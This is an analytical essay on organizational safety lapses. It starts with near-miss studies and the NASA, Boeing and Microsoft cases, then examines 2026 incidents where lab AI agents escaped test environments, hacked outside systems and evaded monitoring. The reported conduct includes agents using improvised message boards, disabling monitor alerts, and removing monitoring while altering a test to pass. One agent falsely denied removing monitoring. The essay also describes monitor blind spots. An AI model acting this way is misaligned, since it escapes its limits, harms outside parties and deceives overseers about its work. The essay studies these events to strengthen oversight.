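Organizations usually relax without deciding to, as people who remember the disaster leave. Suppose a factory adds a second inspection after a fatal accident. For a year or so, everyone understands why it is there. Then some of the people who remember the accident leave, and their replacements see only an inspection that takes an hour and hasn't found a fault in three years. A new manager who has to cut costs will naturally ask what it is for. The manager can't tell from three years without a fault whether the inspection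 is useless or is the reason workers do the job properly.

### Lucky escapes

People also mistake near misses for successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and only the failure led to significantly different ratings.

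In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported one such exercise in the Harvard Business Review in 2011. Participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover on a day with a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, which had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half also heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

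Surviving a storm is some evidence that storms are less dangerous than people feared, so feeling reassured is sometimes reasonable. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the odds. A near miss can also contain strong evidence of danger, which people ignore when they count the near miss as a success.

A hypothetical example shows how much information organizations can lose when they judge a run only by whether it caused harm. Suppose a lab has a barrier around its test environment that fails in 1% of runs if engineers built it well and in 20% if they built it badly. The lab thinks the two are equally likely. One in ten failures causes harm. In the next run, the barrier fails but no harm follows. An engineer who takes the failure into account should now be about 95% sure that the barrier is bad. A manager who notes only that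 the run ended without harm will put the chance at 49.5%, and so trust the barrier slightly more than before.

Another team found a similar bias in pilots. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes a study in which 142 pilots read about flights that took off into questionable weather. They judged a pilot who flew into cloud and managed to turn back much like one who had no trouble, even though both had made the same decision. Most participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience, so airline captains might do better.

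*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that didn't happen, and fewer if they see it as a disaster that almost did. Companies seem to learn from a near miss only when the danger is obvious. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that American airlines improved after accidents and after near misses that were plainly dangerous, but not after those that looked harmless.

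Leaders can make some difference. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study of problems on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was better at recognizing near misses in periods when its leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. Other things also changed at NASA in those two decades, so the leaders' emphasis on safety may not explain all of the improvement.

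### How long a lesson lasts

Actual failures seem to teach organizations more. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) studied more than 4,600 attempts to reach orbit in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organizations retained 89% of what they learned from a failure but only 34% of what they learned from a success, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

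If an organization kept 89% of its knowledge from a failure each year, it would lose half in about six years. After 17 years, the time between NASA's two shuttle disasters, it would have about 14% left.

These figures may be partly a statistical illusion. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* criticizes a common method that predicts the next failure from running totals of past successes and failures, and lists Madsen and Desai among the researchers who used it. In any series of launches between one failure and the next, the new failure comes when the total of successes is highest, so success appears to lead to failure. To fit the data, the calculation then has to make past failures look helpful. In the paper's simulations, nobody learned anything, but the method still regularly produced statistically significant evidence of learning.

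They then analyzed 111,719 American liver transplants with a safer statistical method. If hospitals learned quickly from failure, a death within a day of surgery should have made the next transplant at the same center safer. They found no sign of this, and if anything the next patient was more likely to die.

The critics do not claim to have refuted any particular study. Their own test covers at most the next ten transplants, so it could miss what an organization learns from an investigation that takes a year. It is still plausible that space agencies learned from exploding rockets, but the 89% figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

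In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler looked more directly at how lessons fade, studying 146 drug companies from 1997 to 2004. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of these companies had a serious error, such as one that led them to withdraw an unsafe drug or add a new boxed warning to a label. Afterward, those companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected to new clinical trials, but the effect wore off over time.

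In *Never Again… Until Next Time*, Polidoro names complacency as the most common cause of forgetting the lessons of a disaster. Staff turnover, reorganizations and new executives also contribute. Outside pressure weakens once the media and the public move on, according to *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review. Polidoro thinks companies swing between safety and other goals because they can't give both their full attention, and he found no company in his sample that did.

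Patents and trials show where a company puts its effort, but not whether its drugs are getting safer. The FDA may have demanded some of the extra trials, in which case a company that stopped after completing them had not forgotten anything. Eight years is also a short time to watch a company learn, forget and learn again. The study is stronger evidence that attention fades than that the cycle repeats endlessly.

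### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

Haunschild and her colleagues based their theory on NASA. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. A rubber seal in one of the booster rockets had let hot gas escape. Gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely, so managers came to accept the damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalization of deviance.

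NASA stopped flying shuttles for 32 months, redesigned the joint and created a safety office at its headquarters. The joint did not cause another accident. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found that the safety office had no direct authority over the shuttle program. Much of the safety staff's funding came from the program they were supposed to check.

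After Challenger, the shuttle flew 87 successful missions in a row. In 1995 a review team led by Christopher Kraft, a former NASA flight director, called the shuttle mature and reliable and recommended cutting back the checks that had built up since the accident. The shuttle program lost about 40% of its purchasing power in roughly a decade, and its workforce shrank from about 30,000 people in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002.

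Even the full run of 87 successful flights was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. A shuttle with a 1-in-50 chance of disaster on each flight would still have had a 17% chance of completing all 87.

NASA had also seen warning signs. The board found that insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on more than 80% of the launches it could check from photographs, although the original design rules prohibited any debris from hitting the shuttle. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of Atlantis's boosters. Managers put off the report on the cause until after Columbia's planned return. Vinit Desai, quoted in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), says NASA reacted mildly because it considered the Atlantis flight a success.

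On 16 January 2003, another piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard. NASA had been pushing to finish the core of the space station by 19 February 2004, and had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. BYU News quotes the accident investigation board as writing that NASA "had conflicting goals of cost, schedule, and safety" and that safety "lost out."

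After Challenger, NASA kept the redesigned booster joint, which worked whether or not anyone remembered why it was there. But NASA lost the habit of treating unexplained damage as a warning, which someone had to choose to do before every flight.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, one faulty sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Boeing redesigned the software to compare two sensors. It also created a safety committee on its board and a central safety organization, and had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to business managers.

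On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. None of the 177 people aboard died, partly because the two seats next to the hole happened to be empty. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's workers had opened the panel to allow a repair and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. They had not recorded opening it, so no inspector knew to check. The only member of the door team with experience opening such panels was on vacation.

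The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then spent six weeks auditing production. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 checks. At Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, the FAA saw mechanics use a hotel key card to check a door seal.

In February 2024, an expert panel that the FAA had appointed before the blowout reported that Boeing's senior managers and other staff had very different views of the company's safety culture. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA said that in one case a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who certified aircraft to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, even though the colleague had found that it did not meet the standards.

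The crashes came from a bad design and the blowout from bad work in the factory, so this is not a simple case of forgetting. The FAA had no comparable audit from 2018, so the factory may have been just as careless before the crashes. Boeing seems to have fixed the design that killed people without fixing a similar problem elsewhere in the company, where staff put delivery dates ahead of checks. Even if nobody at Boeing forgot anything, that counts against the broad claim that practice becomes more rigorous wherever safety depends on it.

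### Microsoft after the Gates memo

In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread rapidly through machines running Microsoft's software. In January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's chairman, sent all employees a memo telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features.

Thousands of Windows developers at Microsoft stopped work on new features for about two months to look for security flaws. In 2004 the company began requiring most of its important products to follow a set of practices called the Security Development Lifecycle. Teams had to think through likely attacks during design, run automated tools on their code and pass a final security review before release.

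Microsoft later published before-and-after counts of the vulnerabilities that became public.

| Product | Period after release | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Windows XP (2001) | 1 year | 119 |
| Windows Vista (2007) | 1 year | 66 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 3 years | 34 |
| SQL Server 2005 | 3 years | 3 |

The company chose these comparisons itself, and a count of known flaws depends on how hard people look. Vista had fewer users at first, which may have made it less interesting to attackers. But people had become better at finding flaws by 2007, which should have raised Vista's count. The 91% fall in the database's known flaws is too large to dismiss easily.

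In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They forged their logins with a Microsoft signing key from 2016. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reported in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. It called the company's security culture inadequate and said Microsoft had drifted away from the attitude in Gates's memo.

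The history of the key shows how a company can let a safeguard lapse. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand. It stopped after this caused a major outage in 2021, and it had not automated the process by the time of the attack. Customers notice an outage right away, but not an old key. Other big cloud companies already had safeguards that Microsoft lacked, so the problem was fixable. The State Department, a customer, discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did.

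Microsoft had started a security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of other priorities, much as Gates had 22 years earlier. The company tied part of its top executives' pay to security, and by September 2024 it said it had automated the replacement of its signing keys.

Then, in July 2025, hackers broke into hundreds of organizations through SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft had released a fix earlier that month, but attackers found a way around it. One incomplete fix in an old product is weak evidence about the whole company, and outsiders have not received another report like the one from 2024. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the review board's members in January 2025.

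### How much Microsoft resembles an AI lab

Microsoft is the closest of these cases to an AI lab. It sells software to a huge number of people, competes on new features and leaves customers with much of the cost of its mistakes. Like a lab, it faces intelligent attackers who look for whatever its engineers missed. No regulator ordered its 2002 reform, so the case shows what a rich software company can achieve voluntarily once its leaders see the danger. The reform achieved a lot, but Microsoft was making basic errors two decades later.

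Comparing the labs to Microsoft is probably too generous to the labs, because Microsoft's main products changed slowly. More than five years passed between Windows XP and Vista, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Microsoft's engineers could stop for two months without missing a generation of products.

Microsoft could also repair most flaws after someone found them, with a patch that changed a few lines of code and left the rest alone. A lab can filter or withdraw a model that it runs itself faster than millions of Windows users can install a patch. But it can't remove a tendency to deceive by editing a few lines, and more training may hide the tendency instead of removing it.

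### What this predicts about labs

NASA, Boeing and Microsoft are famous partly because they failed again, so they don't show how often reforms fade. The pattern is still specific enough to be wrong about AI labs. It suggests four predictions:

- A lab that goes 18 months without a publicly known incident will weaken some of the checks that slow its work.
- Automatic safeguards will last longer than rules that depend on someone deciding to stop.
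- The next serious failure will usually come in a different part of the work from the last one, but for a similar reason.
- Incidents that harm outsiders will lead to more lasting changes than equally dangerous ones that do not.

The 18 months are a guess. Boeing had under five years between the second crash and the blowout, and NASA and Microsoft took about two decades. The guess is shorter because labs change their products and systems much faster.

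The first prediction can be tested at OpenAI starting from late 2026, when the company had just adopted costly new monitoring and stricter rules for pausing work after an alert. If OpenAI is still as strict after 18 quiet months, the prediction will have failed there. Spending less on computing would not by itself prove that the company had relaxed, because better software might do the same job with less computing. To settle the question, OpenAI could plant known faults and publish how many its monitors caught each year.

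AI labs may not go long enough without an incident to show whether they would relax. If agents keep breaking into other companies' systems every few months, staff are unlikely to forget the danger. A lab might then keep its checks for years, and outsiders would still not know whether it would keep them once the incidents stopped.

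## How labs responded when their own agents broke into outside systems

The 2026 agent incidents are close to a before-and-after test of whether labs become more rigorous once they see the danger. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to do better on the test. Within about three weeks, Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed that their own models had broken into outside systems during tests. Most of the before-and-after evidence concerns OpenAI, because it has published a lot about what it knew beforehand and what it changed afterwards.

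### What OpenAI knew before July

OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face.

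The leaders who handled the outage did not realize that agents had been communicating, or why that mattered, although another team had seen signs of it weeks earlier. They repaired the service and closed a hole, which is a normal response to an outage. Nobody seems to have asked whether the tests should stay off until someone understood what the agents had been doing.

An earlier case may have occurred outside the company. Fortune (2026) describes a report by outside researchers on agents that used a German wiki as a message board. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities linked to OpenAI. The researchers concluded that OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down, which is a reasonable inference, though it rests on the timing of some visits.

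OpenAI had not disclosed the wiki case. In a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be written up in publications such as system cards. It also said it had already reported early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. Treating misalignment as research explains much of what happened in May and June. A researcher can reasonably take a few weeks to study an agent's strange behavior, while a security engineer would treat the same behavior as an intrusion.

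OpenAI sometimes treated such behavior as a reason to stop. It withdrew one model from employees after a limited internal rollout. According to IT Brief New Zealand, that model had kept probing its environment when it hit a restriction, whereas earlier models tended to give up. OpenAI rebuilt parts of its monitoring before letting employees use the model again.

Before July, OpenAI's monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in which it deliberately asked models to hack. Those tests also ran without several protections that customers' models have. OpenAI later found that the model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions.

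OpenAI has also replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Still, even a much slower monitor would have left time to stop the agents.

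### What changed in August

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and it said so publicly the next day. It locked away the weights of the research model mainly responsible. It stopped running its strongest models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let these jobs resume one at a time as it checked them.

On 18 August, OpenAI published rules that extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. These rules would have covered the July tests. OpenAI also promised barriers designed so that breaking into a single job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28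 August.

OpenAI reassigned staff as well as changing its rules. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation, cites one source who said that about a quarter of the engineers responsible for production systems switched to security work in August. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns for years, including with top executives and the board. Staff had complained that too many employees could read internal documents and that the company did not check some of its software tools carefully enough. If they are right, the July break-in led OpenAI to act on some concerns its employees had already raised.

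OpenAI spent money and time on these measures, which changed its practice as well as its written policy. But Mia Glaese, a vice president of research, acknowledged to reporters that model capabilities were advancing so fast that the measures were "by no means sufficient" (Mint).

Some of the measures were also less finished than they sounded. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it "now" required stronger isolation for jobs that ran untrusted code. Eight days later it wrote that it was "implementing" that isolation. Both statements can be true, because a company can require something it hasn't built yet, and this is safe if the affected work stays off until it is built. OpenAI said that many Astra jobs did stay off. But a reader of the 18 August announcement could easily have thought the isolation was already in place everywhere.

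### The alert that did not stop the run

On 20 September, a research model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. A configuration error let it get around restrictions on internet access, and it put a question to an outside chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports, based on OpenAI's timeline, that the monitoring system detected the access after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours.

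Under the August rules, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. This alert was true, so if the rule applied, the run should have stopped no later than about 45 minutes after the access. It continued for well over an hour and a half past that point.

According to NDTV, OpenAI said an automatic stop should have ended the run but never came, which caused "confusion" over what to do. Staff seem to have been counting on the automatic stop by then, and when it didn't happen, some apparently wondered whether the run was meant to continue. If so, adding automation weakened the human part of the safeguard, since a reviewer who knows the run won't stop unless she stops it has less reason to hesitate.

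A drill would probably have exposed this delay. OpenAI could have planted a fake escape in a training run in early September and timed how long staff took to stop it. Fortunately, the agent in the real incident never identified the person it was looking for, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). But an agent attacking a hospital would have had the same two and a half hours to act.

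The investigation also found that other agents had reached outside services in the same way, and that the monitoring system had rated the severity of some of those cases too low. In some, it had treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that the agent had failed to get out, even though its requests had gone out.

The August rules therefore had mixed results in their first month. Monitoring worked well, and OpenAI noticed within minutes a kind of behavior it had missed for days in July. The barriers worked less well, since a single configuration error opened a path to the internet after OpenAI had said that one compromised job or service shouldn't be enough to do so. A misconfiguration is not quite the same as a compromise, so OpenAI may have kept to the letter of its description. The rule about pausing depended on people being willing to interrupt a training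 run already under way, and it failed in the first case the public can check.

### The second pause

OpenAI then paused training, testing and internal use with tools for its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October. The company said it would start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. It also blocked the route the model had used in two independent ways, either of which should be enough on its own.

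Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, using code and hints from its researchers. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services. According to a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, these let the agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found. It added that it had not found a route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That claim is carefully limited, since it does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

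OpenAI had also attacked and hardened its research environments during the August pause. Either that effort was less thorough, the attacking agents had since improved, or OpenAI had introduced new holes. In any case, a lab that finds serious holes in a second search of the same kind should expect a third to find more. Exame notes that OpenAI hasn't physically disconnected the training environments, because it needs some connections to run them, and that the company admits future models may find other ways out.

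Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also reported several new vulnerabilities on 22 October, from a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

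### What happened after the restart

Two days after training resumed, an agent at OpenAI switched off a monitoring system's alerts, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). A researcher had asked the agent to turn employees' feedback into test tasks and, to prevent leaks, told it not to send messages. The agent and a helper it had delegated to decided that the instruction also covered the monitor's warnings to the researcher. The monitor kept running and recording, but its warnings no longer reached anyone.

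On 6 October an agent using GPT-6 Astra was moving code. Another agent had warned it not to disable monitoring, even temporarily, but its helper removed the monitoring and changed a test that checked for monitoring so that it checked for the absence of monitoring. When someone asked whether the monitoring was still there, Astra replied that it hadn't removed any active monitoring system. OpenAI calls this statement false.

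OpenAI detected both cases on the same day. It has not concluded that the agents were deliberately evading oversight, and they may have put their task first without understanding what the monitoring was for. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have "a satisfying explanation" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). Both cases were internal, and OpenAI listed no outside victims.

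Neither case triggered an automatic stop, because neither received the highest severity rating. OpenAI had just spent 11 days repairing a system that had rated some escapes too low. These two may have deserved a lower rating because nothing got out, but a lab that rates such cases by the harm they caused will tend to rate them too low, since removing the monitor would make a later escape hard to see. OpenAI also found several earlier cases in which code had started to go live with monitoring disabled.

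### How much of the repair is finished

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds. Every job has an identification number, which the software that runs the models checks with Control Room before producing anything. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that all requests fail if Control Room breaks down, so a fault stops the research instead of letting it run unchecked. This is a good design because it gives researchers a strong reason to keep the safeguard working.

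However, the 35 seconds begin only once someone or something has decided to stop the job. In September, the alert and the start of the human review took about 18 minutes, and most of the remaining two hours or so seems to have been lost to confusion over whether to act. Control Room shortens only the last step. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that, under the safeguards OpenAI described on 18 November, work also now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. If that works, nobody would have to decide whether to stop the job in a repeat of the September case.

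CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or said how often the company has used it. The table separates what OpenAI has put in place from what it has only promised, based mostly on the company's own account.

| Change | Status by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitors on training and tests that use tools | In use, and raised the September alert in 15 minutes |
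| Pausing within 30 minutes unless a top-priority alert is false | Announced in August; the September run went on for 2.5 hours |
| Two independent blocks on the route used in September | Done |
| Control Room | In use for research, with no independent test published |
| Automatic stop if a model in training reaches the internet | Described as in place on 18 November |
| Automatic stop if an agent tries to disable monitoring | Done |
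| Automatic shutdown of jobs that lack the required monitoring | Still in development in late October |
| Outside evaluators with the same access as employees | Pilot under way, with narrower access |
| Common limits on development for all labs | Proposed |

OpenAI was planning another internal security drive in November with an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, and it more than quadrupled the rewards it pays outsiders for finding critical flaws.

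In August OpenAI relied on people to pause a run, and by November it had automated much of that process. This is encouraging because automatic safeguards should last longer once the memory of July fades, as NASA's redesigned booster joint did after Challenger. It is less encouraging that OpenAI had already named fully automatic shutdown in severe cases as an end goal in August, but built the system to enforce it only after a second escape.

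### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during tests that went back to April. It then halted cybersecurity tests run by outside partners, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and reassigned about 150 engineers. The reassignment may matter most, since a pause has little lasting effect unless someone uses the time to fix something.

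Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an article for Axios, that Anthropic has also commissioned an outside safety organization to examine its models' behavior. Mills also reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic had made those tasks impossible to solve without escaping, so the rate in ordinary work would be much lower. But models released after the summer still sometimes try to escape, so the barriers around them have to hold even if training has improved.

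Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system. It attributed the model's internet access to a mistake by an independent testing company, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The testing company may well have made the configuration error, but that doesn't explain why the model attacked an outside system once it was online. A lab that blames the whole incident on a contractor may conclude that it has little to change in its own practices.

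### Whether the labs reacted as a skeptic expected

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, had considered this situation two years earlier in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024). He imagined a company that uses AIs for almost all its research and catches one of them trying to escape. He thought the company might well keep using the model, though many people assumed that such a discovery would make it stop. Some staff would be horrified, but others could say that it was a single odd case, that nobody knew what it meant, and that competitors would carry on regardless.

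OpenAI stopped some of its training twice, for 25 days in all, withdrew the model mainly responsible for the July attack, and publicly called that attack a "warning shot". It later scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra.

Shlegeris was close to right in other ways. OpenAI decided for itself when to end each pause, and it began releasing Astra less than eight weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Sources told Mills that some people at OpenAI saw the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, partly because the testing had been unusual and the model was never meant for release. They expected later incidents to be less severe, and so far they seem to have been right. But the attack had precursors at OpenAI, and milder versions happened at two other labs, so "one-off" doesn't describe it well. Mills also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents,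 though these include failed attempts and tests that tried to provoke bad behavior, and most are not known to have harmed anyone.

The comparison is not quite fair to Shlegeris, because his imaginary company had stronger evidence. It had caught an AI trying to escape its developers, while OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test, and some refused to join in once they saw what the others were doing. OpenAI's moderate response to this weaker evidence doesn't show how it would respond to the case he imagined.

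His company would also have found it much harder to stop. If AIs do nearly all of a lab's research, switching them off halts nearly all of that research. OpenAI's researchers could still do useful work during an 11-day pause. As labs hand more of their research to their models, they will lose more research with each day of a pause, so the pauses of 2026 may make labs look more willing to stop than they will be later.

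### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development to give people more time to understand and deal with the risks. Four days later OpenAI wrote that it did not think the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, OpenAI wrote this when it released six incident reports and a new policy of disclosing such incidents even when they caused no harm.

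That policy clearly improves on the handling of the wiki case. Calls for a slowdown have produced less. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards and to argue for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. By the end of November, there was still no binding joint slowdown, and shared limits were only a proposal. Companies that paused had each decided to do so individually.

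Those companies also couldn't see much of what the others were doing. In its 30 November essay, OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts trouble in roughly this situation.

OpenAI disclosed its September pause within days, but didn't announce until 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. A rival deciding in mid-October whether to hold back could have thought OpenAI was still paused. Labs that wanted to pause together would have to announce restarts as promptly as pauses, and let someone check both.

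Amodei had also committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. On 16 November, OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had described. thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. Because it is a pilot, OpenAI may widen the access later.

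### Why a quiet autumn proves little

By early December, nine weeks after OpenAI resumed training, no new break-in to an outside system on the scale of the one at Hugging Face seems to have become public. That alone does not show that the repairs worked.

Suppose that serious cases happen at random, on average once every ten weeks. That was the gap between the Hugging Face break-in and the September escape, although two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and the September one did little harm. The chance of no serious case in t weeks is then exp(−t/10). Even a lab that had improved nothing would therefore have had a chance of exp(−0.9), or about 41%, of going nine weeks in the autumn without one.

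If OpenAI had halved the rate, the chance of nine quiet weeks would be 64%. That is only about 1.6 times the chance if nothing had changed, so the quiet spell should persuade a skeptic only slightly. If the rate were unchanged, it would take about 30 weeks for the chance of an unbroken quiet spell to fall to 5%.

This assumes that OpenAI notices each case immediately, but it often hasn't. In June one of its agents got into an Australian government health portal while looking up spending on medicines. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government in September.

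| Case | Began | OpenAI noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days |
| Outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | About 15 minutes |
| Monitoring alerts switched off | 3 October | 3 October | Same day |
| Monitoring removed from code | 6 October | 6 October | Same day |

The table shows far faster detection after August. Some of that improvement is surely real, given how much more OpenAI now monitors, but the table overstates it because recent cases that are slow to be discovered are missing. An October case that took as long to find as the Australian one would not have turned up until late November or December. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, and Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had rated two of them critical but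 had not discovered or disclosed them until months later.

Slow detection makes the quiet autumn much weaker evidence of improvement. If every serious case took 54 days to find, OpenAI would know after nine weeks only about cases from the first nine days. Even if nothing had improved, there would be an 88% chance of no known serious cases. The public also depends on what OpenAI chooses to publish. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's untested allegation that the company had disclosed only 27 of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents.

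Weeks are also a poor unit for this because the number of agent runs can change. If a lab runs ten times as many agent jobs in the spring as in the autumn, its agents have ten times as many chances to escape, so a month without incidents in the spring would be much stronger evidence than one in the autumn. OpenAI could make the record far more informative by publishing how many agent runs it monitored each month, how many serious cases it found, and how long it took to find them.

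## Whether outside enforcement makes the tightening last

OpenAI decides whether to publish such figures and how long to keep the checks it added in 2026. NASA, Boeing and Microsoft all let their own checks weaken or left gaps elsewhere. Outsiders can make such lapses harder by requiring practices that are now voluntary.

Suppose a lab has a rule that two people must approve any connection between a training job and the internet. A disclosure law could make the lab publish the rule and publicly report serious breaches, but the lab might get away with leaving one out unless an employee spoke up. An inspector could check the connection logs for missing approvals and, if she found any, order the lab to stop or tell someone who has that power. Under a penalty law, an agency could fine the lab for each missing approval it found. Liability usually comes last, after the lab's agent has damaged someone's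 servers, the owner has sued, and a court makes the lab pay.

Penalties and inspections are each weak alone. A fine for hiding incidents deters nobody if officials have no way to look for them, and a lab can ignore an inspector with no enforcement power. The nuclear regulator and an insurer backed INPO, while Responsible Care let companies grade themselves.

### What the laws require, and how far inside a lab they reach

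The European Union has the largest fines. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order its developer to fix or withdraw it.

But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Most of the big labs, though not Meta, which refused, signed a code of practice that narrows this gap by having them assess risks while they are still developing a model for sale. A research model that a lab never means to release, like one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, may fall outside the rules altogether.

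California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the dangers of models they use only internally, including the danger that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those dangers, and they can't punish certain employees for reporting serious ones.

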